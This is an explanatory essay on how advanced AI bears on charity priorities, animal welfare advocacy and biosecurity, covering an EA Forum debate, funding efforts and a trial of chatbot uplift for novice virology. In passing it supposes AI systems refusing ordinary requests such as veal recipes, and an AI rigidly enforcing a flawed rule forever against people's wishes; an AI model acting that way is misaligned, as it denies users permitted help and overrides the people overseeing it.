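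Programmes become less valuable if their benefits come late and depend on the economy staying roughly as it is. Examples include training for call-centre work and searching for drug compounds by methods that AI will soon make cheaper. Deworming also loses value if its main benefit is higher earnings decades later. Adding a 10% obsolescence discount to GiveWell's 4% would leave those earnings with about an eighth of their current estimated value, so a programme that relied on them would need to score about 48 times GiveWell's benchmark today to stay above the new bar of six times the benchmark. Reid singles out a contraceptive grant that scores about 19. But the 2022 post proposed a total rate of only 7%, which cuts deworming's value by 45–46%, and a programme would then need a score of about 11. Some deworming programmes might still reach that because the pills are cheap.

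## If AI goes well for people, will it go well for animals?

The economic growth that lifted many people out of poverty also brought factory farming. An AI transition that makes everyone healthy and rich could still be terrible for animals. It could also make farming them pointless. Users of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, spent the last full week of March 2026 debating which is more likely.

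### A vote without a number

The statement for the EA Forum's debate week of 23–29 March was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). In the earlier announcement, the wording was "probably go well", with a suggestion to read "probably" as a 70% chance. A still earlier draft, in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, covered all "other sentient beings", which could include AI systems. In *AGI & Animals*, the organiser, Tremlett (2026), restricted the question mainly to non-human animals but deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined.

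Anyone with an account could vote by placing an icon on a scale from disagreement to agreement. The EA Forum published the final vote as an image, without figures. Steven Rouk, who took part in the discussion, saw "a bit of a majority" disagreeing, with one cluster who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and a large gap where people who mostly agreed would have been. Because the voters were self-selected, the result is weak evidence of what effective altruists in general think, and weaker evidence of what experts on farming or AI think.

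People also used the scale differently, so a position on it can't be read as a probability. Michael Dickens thought there was about a 70% chance that AGI would go well for animals, and reasoned, half seriously, that this put him exactly in the middle. Tristan Katz voted 20% because he put the chance at 20%. Jim Buhler voted 0%, though he thinks nobody is in a position to say whether AGI would be good or bad for animals.

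### Going well compared with what?

The most careful estimate of the week, about 30%, came from Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies the welfare of wild animals. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they are at least as well off as they are now. He counts it as going well for animals only if their ratio of good experiences to bad ones is meaningfully higher than today and the good experiences outweigh the bad overall.

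His estimate depends partly on these definitions. Eckerström Liedholm thinks it somewhat more likely than not that wild animals' lives contain more bad than good. If he is right, a future in which people closed every factory farm but left nature alone could still fail his test, because wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. Someone who shared all his beliefs about the future but asked only whether animals would be better off than they are today could give a much higher number.

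Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, distinguished two readings of the statement in Tremlett's thread. The causal reading is that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubts this, since developers may align AGI mainly by having it imitate the values of people in 2025. The evidential reading is that if we learn AGI has gone well for humans, by whatever means, we should expect it to have gone well for animals too. He is more hopeful about this reading, because such a world probably has rapid growth and new technology that would move it away from factory farms. He voted near the middle to hedge between the two.

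An advocate deciding whether ordinary alignment work will protect animals needs to know whether making AI go well for people would cause it to go well for animals (the causal reading). Most of the hopeful arguments instead support the evidential reading, that AI going well for people is a sign that it will go well for animals too.

### Meat without animals

The most popular of these arguments is that AI will make meat substitutes so good and cheap that farmers stop raising animals. The usual example is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells. In *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026), a forum user called Bella gives a more than 20% chance that transformative AI will produce a "technological roadmap" within about 15 years to cultivated meat that competes on price, taste and convenience. The remaining problems are largely scientific, and several teams can work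 on them in parallel. The relevant cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours, so an automated laboratory could run many experiments quickly. Bella's main reason for doubt is that AI will make conventional farming cheaper too.

AI can probably improve animal farming less than it can improve the alternatives. Lewis Bollard, who writes the farm animal newsletter for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued in *What could AI mean for animals?* that an animal's body will always limit how efficient a farm can become, while producers who grow meat from cells have far more freedom. Erich Grunewald made a similar point during the debate week. He argued that animal meat is already nearly as tasty, cheap and convenient as it will get, while the alternatives can still improve a lot.

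*AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* predicts that cultivated and farmed meat will cost about the same once technology reaches its limits, because the price of both will depend mostly on feedstocks such as corn and soy. Cultivated meat should have an advantage because animals use energy to grow bones and think. But smaller animals waste less energy this way, and shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain. On this view, AI may help cultivated meat replace beef long before it replaces shrimp, which are farmed in far greater numbers than cattle.

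### Five hurdles

Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities wrote the week's fullest examination of cultivated meat. She argues that science is only the first of several hurdles, and that AGI would help least with the later ones. She gave each hurdle an example probability to show how quickly the odds shrink, but stressed that these were not forecasts.

| Hurdle | McKay's example | What stands in the way |
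|---|---|---|
| Science | 95% | Growing whole cuts such as steak, and keeping cells productive in very large tanks |
| Manufacturing | 85% | An industry that has hardly any factories |
| Regulation | 50% | Separate and cautious approval in each country |
| Politics | 40% | Bans in several US states, Italy and Hungary |
| Consumers | 70% | Distrust of food that seems unnatural |

If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all five is about 11%.

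The manufacturing figure looks generous. McKay cites an estimate that, at current productivity, making just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of today's entire pharmaceutical industry. Scaled up proportionally, making all of the world's meat would take roughly 3,700 to 14,700 times the industry's capacity. AI could make each bioreactor far more productive, but producers would still have to build a great many of them.

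The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose every hurdle has a 70% chance of falling. If they are independent, the chance that all five fall is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Now suppose that there is a 40% chance of an AI transition so thorough that it clears all five at once, and that otherwise each has an independent 50% chance. Each hurdle still falls with a probability of 70% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but the chance that all of them fall is

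0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 42%

One reader of McKay's post thought a common cause of this kind was very likely. The reader argued that superintelligence would probably follow soon after AGI, and that it makes little sense to imagine AI outperforming nearly everyone while regulators and voters carry on as before. McKay replied that people might insist on human officials and familiar food for quite some time. Facts about meat won't settle this disagreement, which is about how quickly AI changes institutions.

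Even if the steps share a common cause, the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, which in McKay's example is politics at 40%. Progress on cultivated meat could also lower those odds, because farm lobbies have more reason to demand bans once it becomes a serious competitor. Bollard has asked whether selling it will still be legal by the time AGI perfects it. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026), a later report that assumes no AGI for five years, lists little that AI can do about bans beyond helping to design campaigns. If AI tools do work as hoped in the laboratory, Rethink Priorities expects institutions or consumers to become the main constraint.

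But the chain is too strict in another way. It gives the chance that everything goes right, in enough places and soon enough, and animals would benefit even if much less went right. Countries without bans could switch first, and legislatures can repeal bans. Plant-based meat is already closer to competing on price, and protein from fungi or bacteria faces different obstacles. So the chance that AI greatly reduces animal farming should be higher than McKay's 11%, perhaps several times higher.

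### Could a richer world simply afford to be kind?

Another hopeful argument relies on wealth. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok* argues that people care about animals to some extent, and that even 1% of an extremely abundant economy would give animals extreme abundance. The forum user OscarD adds that when intelligence costs almost nothing, practical constraints matter less and people's ultimate values matter more. Many people value animal welfare, and hardly anyone values animal suffering for its own sake.

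The best reply is in Bollard's newsletter. He wrote that the world could already pay to end factory farming many times over, and "we just choose not to". Some experts then thought AGI might be decades away, but his argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. He noted that the meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which made it more efficient, but largely ignored technologies that would mainly have spared animals pain, such as a vaccine that replaces the surgical castration of piglets.

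The 1% argument works better for extreme poverty, which costs roughly the same to end however large the economy becomes. People tend to eat more meat as they get richer, so the number of farmed animals can grow with the economy. McKay worries that incomes could surge before the substitutes are ready, and that factory farming would then expand and become harder to displace.

Wealth could also undermine the argument that cheap substitutes will replace meat. If a steak costing hundreds of dollars were a trivial expense, people wouldn't have to switch to cultivated meat to save money. They would choose by taste, habit and conscience. They could also easily afford meat from animals that had lived well, so the outcome would depend heavily on how much they cared about animals.

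### Whose values would the AI have?

Grunewald thinks that people treat pets and working animals better than they used to, but that cheap animal products have so far outweighed this progress. He expects animals to be better off overall eventually, as he thinks people were some time after the industrial revolution. Several other participants in Tremlett's thread drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argued that technology has mostly been good for people and bad for animals, and that nobody has explained why AGI should be different. McKay notes that rich societies built factory farms in the same period that their citizens reported more concern for animals.

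That record should be strong evidence of how animals will fare if AI mainly makes existing industries more productive. It is weaker evidence if AI replaces those industries, because factory farms spread when they were the cheapest way to make meat and could disappear when they no longer are.

Eckerström Liedholm is pessimistic mostly because of alignment itself. He thinks AGI is most likely to go well for humans if its developers align it with something close to the values of an average person today, and such a person tolerates factory farming and rarely thinks about suffering in the wild. Indifference to animals would then be part of successful alignment. Two years earlier, *The real AI nightmare* (2024), an op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, had raised a broader version of this worry. It warned that nearly all discussion of AI risk concerned systems that defy human wishes and neglected what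 might happen if they fulfil them.

If lock-in then fixed those values, the moral progress that Grunewald hopes for would stop. Eckerström Liedholm expects an early AGI to be worse for animals than a late one, because values would have less time to improve before lock-in.

A sufficiently intelligent AI might instead work out that animal suffering matters. Katz thinks an AI that started from human values and removed their biases and inconsistencies would care more about animals than people do. Another participant, Elif Özdemir, objected that humans are far more intelligent than other animals and have used that intelligence mostly to exploit them. She argued that if moral concern reliably followed from intelligence, there would be little need for alignment research.

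Today's models provide a little evidence. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines for AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added the welfare of animals and all sentient beings to the values its model Claude has to weigh. Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate who studies how AI models treat animals, reported that the next generation of Claude did significantly better on a benchmark of harm to animals. He first thought this addition might be the reason, but after further research he withdrew that explanation and gave more credit to Anthropic's general approach of teaching values rather than just obedience.

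This correction slightly favours the hopeful side, since it suggests that concern for animals can come from broader values without a specific instruction. Kankyoku still wants developers to train models specifically on animal welfare, because models can give compassionate answers when asked about ethics and then disregard ethics during a long practical task.

An AI that took animals' interests fully into account might not be good for people, either. Eckerström Liedholm warns that if an AI counted the welfare of every tiny sea creature, human welfare could count for almost nothing. He would rather have developers give an AI some concern for animals than make total animal welfare its final goal.

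### Animals in the wild

None of the arguments about meat apply to wild animals, which are the great majority of animals. Cultivated chicken, for example, would not help a wild mouse with parasites. People have little economic reason to help wild animals, and many would object to interfering with nature at all.

AGI could make such help possible for the first time. OscarD thinks things can go well for wild animals only if a superintelligence eventually reshapes nature to contain less suffering. But people could also multiply that suffering by taking ecosystems to other planets, which OscarD agreed was a big risk when another user raised it. Eckerström Liedholm describes an asymmetry for people who care most about preventing suffering: the number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, but people could seed a very large number of planets with life.

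Factory farms in space look less likely. Kankyoku takes the idea seriously, but Bollard considers them a cumbersome way to feed a colony. Other participants pointed out that a settlement short of energy and materials would be unlikely to keep cows.

With so little evidence, a guess about planets nobody has reached can decide the answer. One participant, MaxReith, treated every uncertain question as a coin toss, including whether farmed or wild animals matter more. He still got a slightly negative result because the worst outcome for wild animals was much larger than the others.

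### Buhler's case for suspending judgement

Buhler thinks people shouldn't base their choice of cause on guesses like these. His argument concerns work to prevent AI from killing or disempowering humanity, which many effective altruists presume to be good for all sentient beings. Without humans in control, there would be almost no animal farming. So if this work succeeds, it prolongs farming, at least until people decide to end it. It can be good for animals overall only if human survival also improves the lives of wild animals enough to outweigh the extra suffering on farms.

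Buhler considers four ways in which it might:

- Humans could fill other planets with happy animals. He knows of nobody who expects this.
- A hostile AI might wipe out wildlife too, which would be a loss if wild animals' lives are good. Many of the ethicists who study the subject think they are bad.
- Humans could deliberately help wild animals. They may never want to on a large scale, and their attempts could backfire.
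- Humans could reduce the number of wild animals by accident, which would be an improvement if those lives are bad. One defender of this view is 65% confident in it, but Buhler sees nothing that makes 65% more reasonable than 37%.

He concludes that we have no good reason to believe that preventing an AI catastrophe helps animals, or that it harms them. He doesn't infer that people should stop doing this work, since they can defend it by its benefits to humans.

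This argument is persuasive about the total effect on all animals. Its comparison with a world without humans has a strange consequence, because saving a child from malaria also adds a person who may eat meat. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, though, and Buhler accepts that the problem is general.

His doubts matter much less for the narrower question of whether farmed animals will be better off than they are now if people stay in control. Prices, bans and the behaviour of AI models are all evidence on that question, and Kankyoku asks it in roughly this form. He says the 70% in the original statement may well be right but still leaves too high a chance of disaster. If there is also a 70% chance that AGI goes well for humans, there is a 49% chance that it goes well for both and a 21% chance that people flourish while animals don't. Using Eckerström Liedholm's 30% instead of the original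 70% raises that second figure to 49%.

Kankyoku wouldn't neglect animals even if the chance of a good outcome for them were 90%. It is clear which outcomes advocates should try to prevent for hens and pigs, at least, but not for wild animals, because an AI that preserved every forest might protect the animals living there or prolong their suffering.

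## What should animal advocates do differently now?

Campaigns to get hens out of cages are slow. Jamie Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, warns that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. Campaigners hope the benefits will then last for decades, but some may never arrive if AI upends farming, law and the economy in the meantime.

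Harris thinks advocates who expect transformative AI soon could reasonably respond in several ways, but not by carrying on as before. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West considered many of the same ideas in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025) and advised against radical change for now. Michael Dickens, who took part in the debate week, objects that much of this planning is for a future that can't plausibly happen.

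### Adapting at once

The most direct proposal is to influence the AI systems themselves. Advocates can ask AI companies to mention animals in the documents that set out the values they want their models to have, such as the constitution Anthropic publishes. They can also write benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions that AI companies use to compare models) that companies might try to do well on, or supply training text that encourages concern for animals. Harris also suggests helping animal advocates get jobs in AI, because he expects influence to concentrate there.

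Those who want to move quickly fear that these openings will close. Max Taylor, whose proposal Vaintrob and West quote, assumes a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years. On that assumption, he thinks the movement should aim to align advanced AI, and the people who control it, with animals' interests by 2030, while continuing some work that would matter if AGI takes much longer.

Harris thinks charities that now campaign on diet or welfare could campaign for acceptance of cultivated meat instead. They might try to prevent an EU-wide ban, which could last for decades, or make sure the meat meets religious dietary rules.

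Some advocates also want to oppose farms run by AI. In precision livestock farming, sensors, cameras and software monitor the animals and control things like feed and temperature. Plant Based News' *AI And Animals* describes a documentary that warns of millions of animals living at ever higher densities without human oversight. Kevin Xia and Max Taylor think the technology could change the daily lives of billions or even trillions of animals a year (*Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, 2026). But a camera that helps a farmer crowd a shed can also spot a sick hen, or show whether a farm has kept its promises. An earlier Open Philanthropy essay suggested that robots might tend to an animal's every need, or that AI might remove the last limits on how badly farmers can treat it.

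Harris warns that clumsy advocacy could alienate the AI researchers whose help advocates need. It could also produce chatbots so insistent about animals that the public turns against them, as some people have turned against AI they consider "woke".

### How long does a cage-free pledge last?

Anima International, an animal charity, commissioned West to advise advocates on AI, and Vaintrob joined him in her own time. Both mostly think about AI and know animal advocacy less well. They spent about three days on the review and describe it as research notes with rough takes. They expect little about the world to be the same by 2035.

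Vaintrob and West separate work that produces results before AI transforms the world from work meant to last beyond that point. The first kind has to be quick. The second needs a specific reason to believe its effects will carry over into a very different world, and without one they value any effects after the change at about zero. They disagree with the common reply that the future is so large that even a tiny chance of improving it outweighs anything more certain. If nobody can say how an action would affect such a world, they argue, it is about as likely to do harm as good.

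Vaintrob and West's main example is cage-free pledges. If an advocate thinks McDonald's will honour its pledge for only ten more years, she should count only the suffering it prevents in those years. A cost-effectiveness estimate for Anima International's work in Poland had assumed that companies' commitments stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West made a rough allowance for AI and got 9 years. They call their discount curve oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it, but they feel fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind.

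The two medians correspond to yearly chances of obsolescence of about 1.9% and 7.4%, if the chance is constant. If a pledge starts helping hens in four years and continues until it becomes obsolete, its expected value at the higher rate is about a fifth of its expected value at the lower rate. Most of the difference comes from benefits lost in distant decades, and little comes from the added risk that the pledge becomes obsolete before it helps any hens.

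Other projects lose much less of their value. The Shrimp Welfare Project supplies electrical stunners to make slaughter more humane. In a comment on the review, Vasco Grilo estimated that a stunner starts working about 1.6 years after a donation, and assumed that its benefits last ten years. By the same calculation, the stunner keeps about 70% of its value. A funder who considered the two projects equally good at the lower discount rate should consider the stunner more than three times as good at the higher one. So even a simple discount can change priorities within ordinary animal work.

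Lewis Bollard doubted that effects after the transition to advanced AI should count for almost nothing. He described six ways the world might look in 2050. The McDonald's pledge is irrelevant in three of them, because no physical humans are left, food has changed completely, or people no longer want McDonald's. In the other three, McDonald's survives a radical change, AGI turns out to be more like the internet, or there is no AGI. Bollard didn't think the first three were obviously more likely.

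West replied that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and that new management by robots would surely give them a stronger one. He also expected a company that could run restaurants without people to soon find something more profitable than battery cages, and possibly more cruel. Dickens put the chance of the scenario with no physical humans at 65%, including a 50% chance that everyone dies, and the chance of no AGI at 15%. He still didn't think ordinary animal work should count for zero.

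The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because two of Bollard's scenarios, no AGI and internet-like AI, don't involve a transformation. The rule about effects beyond the change doesn't apply to them, and a yearly discount already allows for the chance that they happen. The remaining disagreement is about the scenario in which McDonald's survives a radical change. Michael St Jules, another commenter, noted that most of the same people would still be alive ten years after AGI, with many of their old tastes. But he also thought they might be so rich that they would pay for cage-free eggs without any pledge, which supports West's conclusion for a different reason.

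### Laws that outlive their purpose

For the long run, Vaintrob and West mainly recommend watching for decisions that AI could make permanent. The US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, which helps keep animal farming in business when demand is low. If AI enforced a law requiring such purchases indefinitely, farms might keep raising animals after people had stopped eating them. An international agreement that protected "historical practices" could have the same effect. Vaintrob and West found no concrete project for preventing this, though they didn't spend much time looking. For now, it is therefore mostly a task for researchers.

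This recommendation brings them closer to Harris on cultivated meat than their general caution suggests. A ban could stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, and they think parts of US law are unusually likely to survive the transition to advanced AI. Preventing a ban would also be useful if AI develops slowly.

Vaintrob and West are much less keen on campaigns against AI-run farming, because new rules would take years to win and the technology they covered might soon be out of date. Anima International had found no such campaign worth running, even without considering AI. Vaintrob and West would still welcome a quick win, but they didn't know of one.

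They also advise advocates not to focus on farms when thinking about the distant future. They expect technology to replace farmed animals as it replaced the ox and the messenger pigeon. People might then keep animals mostly out of sentiment, and wild animals would be most likely to suffer.

### Would an AI's concern for animals last?

Advocates may well be able to make today's models kinder to animals, but Vaintrob and West doubt that this will make much difference to later, far more powerful systems. The effect could carry over, because a company might copy its constitution from one model to the next, and today's models produce some of the training data for their successors. But developers could change their methods completely, or remove any value that annoys customers. A model that refuses to explain how to cook veal, for example, would cost its developer money.

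Even if an AI system's values lasted, they might not determine what happens to animals. Farmers who care more about their hens can't easily run a cruelty-free farm today, because it costs more and competitors would undercut them. AI systems could face similar pressure, and those that sacrifice efficiency for animals could lose out to the rest. People might also keep the important decisions for themselves.

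The change could also backfire. An AI with firm views about how farmers should keep hens might preserve a reformed kind of egg farming that would otherwise have disappeared. West's own example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives all beings a right not to have their genes modified in ways that threaten their integrity. An AI that enforced the declaration forever might stop people from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain, even though the declaration sounds friendly to animals.

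Dickens replied that a superintelligence that misread its instructions that badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. This is a good answer to the egg-farm example, where the AI misunderstands what people wanted, but not to West's example, because an AI could understand a bad rule perfectly and still enforce it.

Vaintrob and West conclude that animal-friendly values are probably good, but less clearly so than one might expect. They would leave the work to people who are well placed to do it, and wouldn't move money from other promising projects without a stronger case. They prefer general values to specific rules about hens. That seems sensible, since an AI that cares about all sentient beings could revise its view of cages as it learned more about hens.

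### Too strange for cultivated-meat politics?

In 2026 Dickens argued that even advocates who take AI seriously don't take it seriously enough. He sees only two plausible futures. In one, AI progress slows down because it hits a limit or people decide to stop it. In the other, superintelligence makes the world radically strange. He doesn't find it plausible that transformative AI will exist and factory farming will continue.

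His reason is that AGI would not only speed up laboratory work but also campaign better than human campaigners and know more about policy than lobbyists. Even if AI somehow stopped at the level of a very clever person, he expects that almost everyone would lose their job and that politics as we know it would probably end. He therefore thinks it makes little sense to predict that AGI will perfect cultivated meat while farm lobbies keep getting it banned. He also thinks that training advocates to use AI, one of the projects Xia and Taylor hoped to fund, will soon be pointless, because smarter AI is easier to work with.

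One reader replied that advocates probably do underrate how strange the future could be, but wasn't convinced that this should much change where the movement puts its resources. The reader was also somewhat pessimistic that research could give usable advice about such a future. Dickens accepted that AGI may not come soon, and saw some merit in ordinary animal work because AI is so unpredictable. He was criticising the belief that AI will revolutionise technology while the rest of society stays the same.

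Anyone who holds that belief does need to give an explanation, but at least two are available. One is that AI has improved fastest at work that computers can check, so it might solve much of the biology of cultivated meat some years before it can replace ministers and lobbyists. A ban passed in those years could matter a great deal, so it is worth opposing such a ban now, but as preparation for the years before AGI rather than after it.

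The other explanation is that people may not want to give up farming animals. Xia (2025), in *Transformative AI and Animals*, imagines a society where nobody has to work, and suggests that meat companies might present themselves as guardians of heritage instead of claiming to feed the world. In the comments on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, one animal advocate suggested that digital minds might settle space and leave Earth to biological humans, who could go on farming animals for a thousand years.

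That post puts the chance that AI ends factory farming at 32%, if humans as we know them still exist. The estimate multiplies an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible by a 40% chance that cultivated meat, or something similar, then makes up most meat production. According to another commenter, effective altruists outside animal welfare are almost certain that AI will end factory farming, while most of those within it find the risk that it continues unacceptably high. The commenter's explanation is that animal advocates want to believe their work is still important, while the others are too confident about a posthuman future and have seen less of how firmly people prefer ordinary meat.

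### Teach AI to care, or call for a pause?

If AI will control the future, advocates could try to make it care about animals, or they could help with the general problem of making AI pursue any chosen goal safely. Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, compared the two. He assumed that:

- Solving the animal problem costs between 3 and 30 times less than solving alignment in general.
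- A dollar spent on it now attracts between 1 and 10 times as much progress by drawing other people into the field.
- It is useful only if someone solves general alignment, which has a 12% chance, and if aligned AI wouldn't be good for animals anyway, which has a 30% chance.

One can roughly reproduce his result by hand, using averages of about 12 and 4 for the two ranges:

12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3 ≈ 1.7

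So a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on general alignment, after allowing for the chance that the progress is useless. But general alignment helps animals only if aligned AI is good for them by default, which has a 70% chance. If we count only the benefits to animals, we therefore divide 1.7 by 0.7, which gives about 2.5. Dickens gets 2.7, with a 90% interval from 0.34 to 7.9, because he also includes the harm if aligned AI is bad for animals.

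He considers the result close, and it is easy to reverse. If the effect of drawing people in is left out, general alignment comes out 1.5 times better for animals. But if aligned AI had only a 30% chance of being good for animals, as Simon Eckerström Liedholm estimated during the debate week, the same calculation would favour work on animals by about 13 to 1.

The largest uncertainty is how bad the bad outcome would be. Dickens assumes it is only 1–10% as bad as the good outcome is good, but admits that one could defend a figure of 100 times or more if people spread wild animals across the universe. Given his 70% chance of the good outcome and 30% chance of the bad one, aligning AI would harm animals on average if the bad outcome were more than about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good. Advocates who fear an outcome that bad should prefer work on animals to general alignment work.

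Dickens tentatively thinks the best thing animal advocates can campaign for is a pause in building superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, though he says he isn't very confident and is still working out the case. He already thought a pause campaign was better than extra alignment research. Since his model doesn't make work on animals look dramatically better than alignment research, he infers that a pause campaign is better than both. This doesn't strictly follow, because if a pause campaign helps animals only twice as much as alignment research does, a 2.7-fold advantage over alignment research still puts work on animals ahead.

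Campaigning for a pause would at least use skills the movement already has. The Midas Project, which a former animal campaigner founded, already uses the tactics of corporate animal campaigns on AI companies. A pause would also give slow campaigns more time to succeed before superintelligence arrives. *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (Dickens, 2026) includes traditional animal advocacy among the things worth doing if superintelligence is a long way off.

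### Small budgets and few results

Very little money has gone into this work. Xia and Taylor's pooled fund opened in January 2026 with just over $300,000 from the Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute. Xia and Taylor planned to make 5 to 20 grants of $10,000–50,000 for training advocates, building the field and practical research. They expected to recommend grants by late July, but no list of recipients seems to be public.

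The Falcon Fund is meant to be larger and faster. In *Manifund's Falcon Fund*, Abramovitch and Austin (2026) set a target of $2 million and promised decisions within a week on grants of $25,000–150,000. Manifund is a platform where donors publish their grants and the reasons for them. Abramovitch and Austin want the fund to pay for, among other projects, more benchmarks, ready-made passages about animals that companies could put in their constitutions, and a watchdog to monitor how farms use AI.

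Sentient Futures, formerly called AI for Animals, is the main organisation building the field. It runs conferences, a residency and an incubator for new projects. The incubator's first eight-week round produced 20 early-stage projects on AI and animals, presented in May 2026 at the *Project Incubator Showcase, Day 2* (2026). Several of them test how language models treat animals, and one tries to measure the models' "true convictions" about animal welfare. Manifund's *Funding compute/API costs for Incubator projects that build nonhuman welfare consideration* budgets $15,000–20,000 for one round's computing costs, or up to $60,000 for three rounds. According to Manifund, another small grant paid only for office rent and led to three public co-working days and about five parties.

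The results so far are modest. Abramovitch and Austin point out that Claude's constitution, an 84-page document from one company, has only one line on animals. They also say that only a handful of benchmarks on harm to animals exist and that no leading AI company has adopted one. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, reports that some of these companies are receptive to using such tests in the later stages of training, but this doesn't commit them to doing so.

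At the Sentient Futures residency, researchers are writing training data meant to help models reason well about animal welfare. In Manifund's *animal welfare midtraining data creation*, the grantmaker who backed the programme called the work promising but speculative, and thought very large effects unlikely at its present scale. One worry was that reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards models for good answers, could remove what the data had taught them.

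Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training a small open model on the data, putting it through the later stage, and measuring its concern for animals before and after. If the concern disappeared, advocates would have good reason to stop paying for such data and spend the money on stunners or a campaign against a cultivated-meat ban. If it survived, that would answer part of Vaintrob and West's first doubt, but not their doubts about competition or bad rules.

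## What does the AI transition change in biosecurity?

AI has already changed biosecurity more visibly than it has changed animal advocacy. In November 2026 the US government tied research money to new checks on synthetic DNA, and the largest AI companies now block answers to some biology questions. But the field is much older than modern AI. Scientists have known for more than twenty years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* points out.

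Successful biological attacks have been extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the usual explanation, which is that the few people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources to do it with a disease. Biosecurity specialists fear that AI could supply the expertise.

### Expertise, new designs and better defences

Chatbots may give more people access to expert knowledge, because they can explain in one answer what a beginner would otherwise have to piece together from many sources.

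AI can also produce biological designs that don't exist in nature. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that AI had helped compose complete, working virus genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. Most companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against lists of known dangers, but Gammack, who runs one of these companies, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that such lists become less reliable as designs look less like anything on them.

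The same abilities could speed up work on vaccines, detection and protective equipment. One startup says its model can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to prevent misuse.

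Experts disagree about how much of this has happened yet. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, calls the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr. He expects that to change as developers improve models built for biology. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI helps people mainly with tasks on a computer rather than in a laboratory.

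### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 had the internet and the best chatbots of the time, without the chatbots' usual safety filters. The other 76 people had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

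Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI didn't measurably help, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

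They then pooled the results from all the tasks, which they hadn't planned to do in advance, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It's therefore possible that AI has no effect or even reduces the chance of success, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely. The AI group also got further through almost every task, although both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

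AI makes a much larger difference to work that needs no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that on one test of practical virology, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55–61%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that novices often fail to get answers from a model that it is able to give.

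The laboratory result may have been weak because such work depends on skills people learn only by doing it, or because the chatbots gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main problem. The new paper found that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, not 21%.

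They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, but only a new trial could show how much more they help.

### Why did companies take precautions without proof?

OpenAI began treating its models as a biological risk while the trial was still running. Under its safety rules, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but would apply the safeguards for a High model anyway. It did the same with GPT-5 a few weeks later. In July 2026 it also classified all three models in a new family as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

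Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level in 2025, partly because people in its tests had made better plans for acquiring biological weapons with the model's help, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Anthropic later said this model couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. It has since tightened its rules because its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*.

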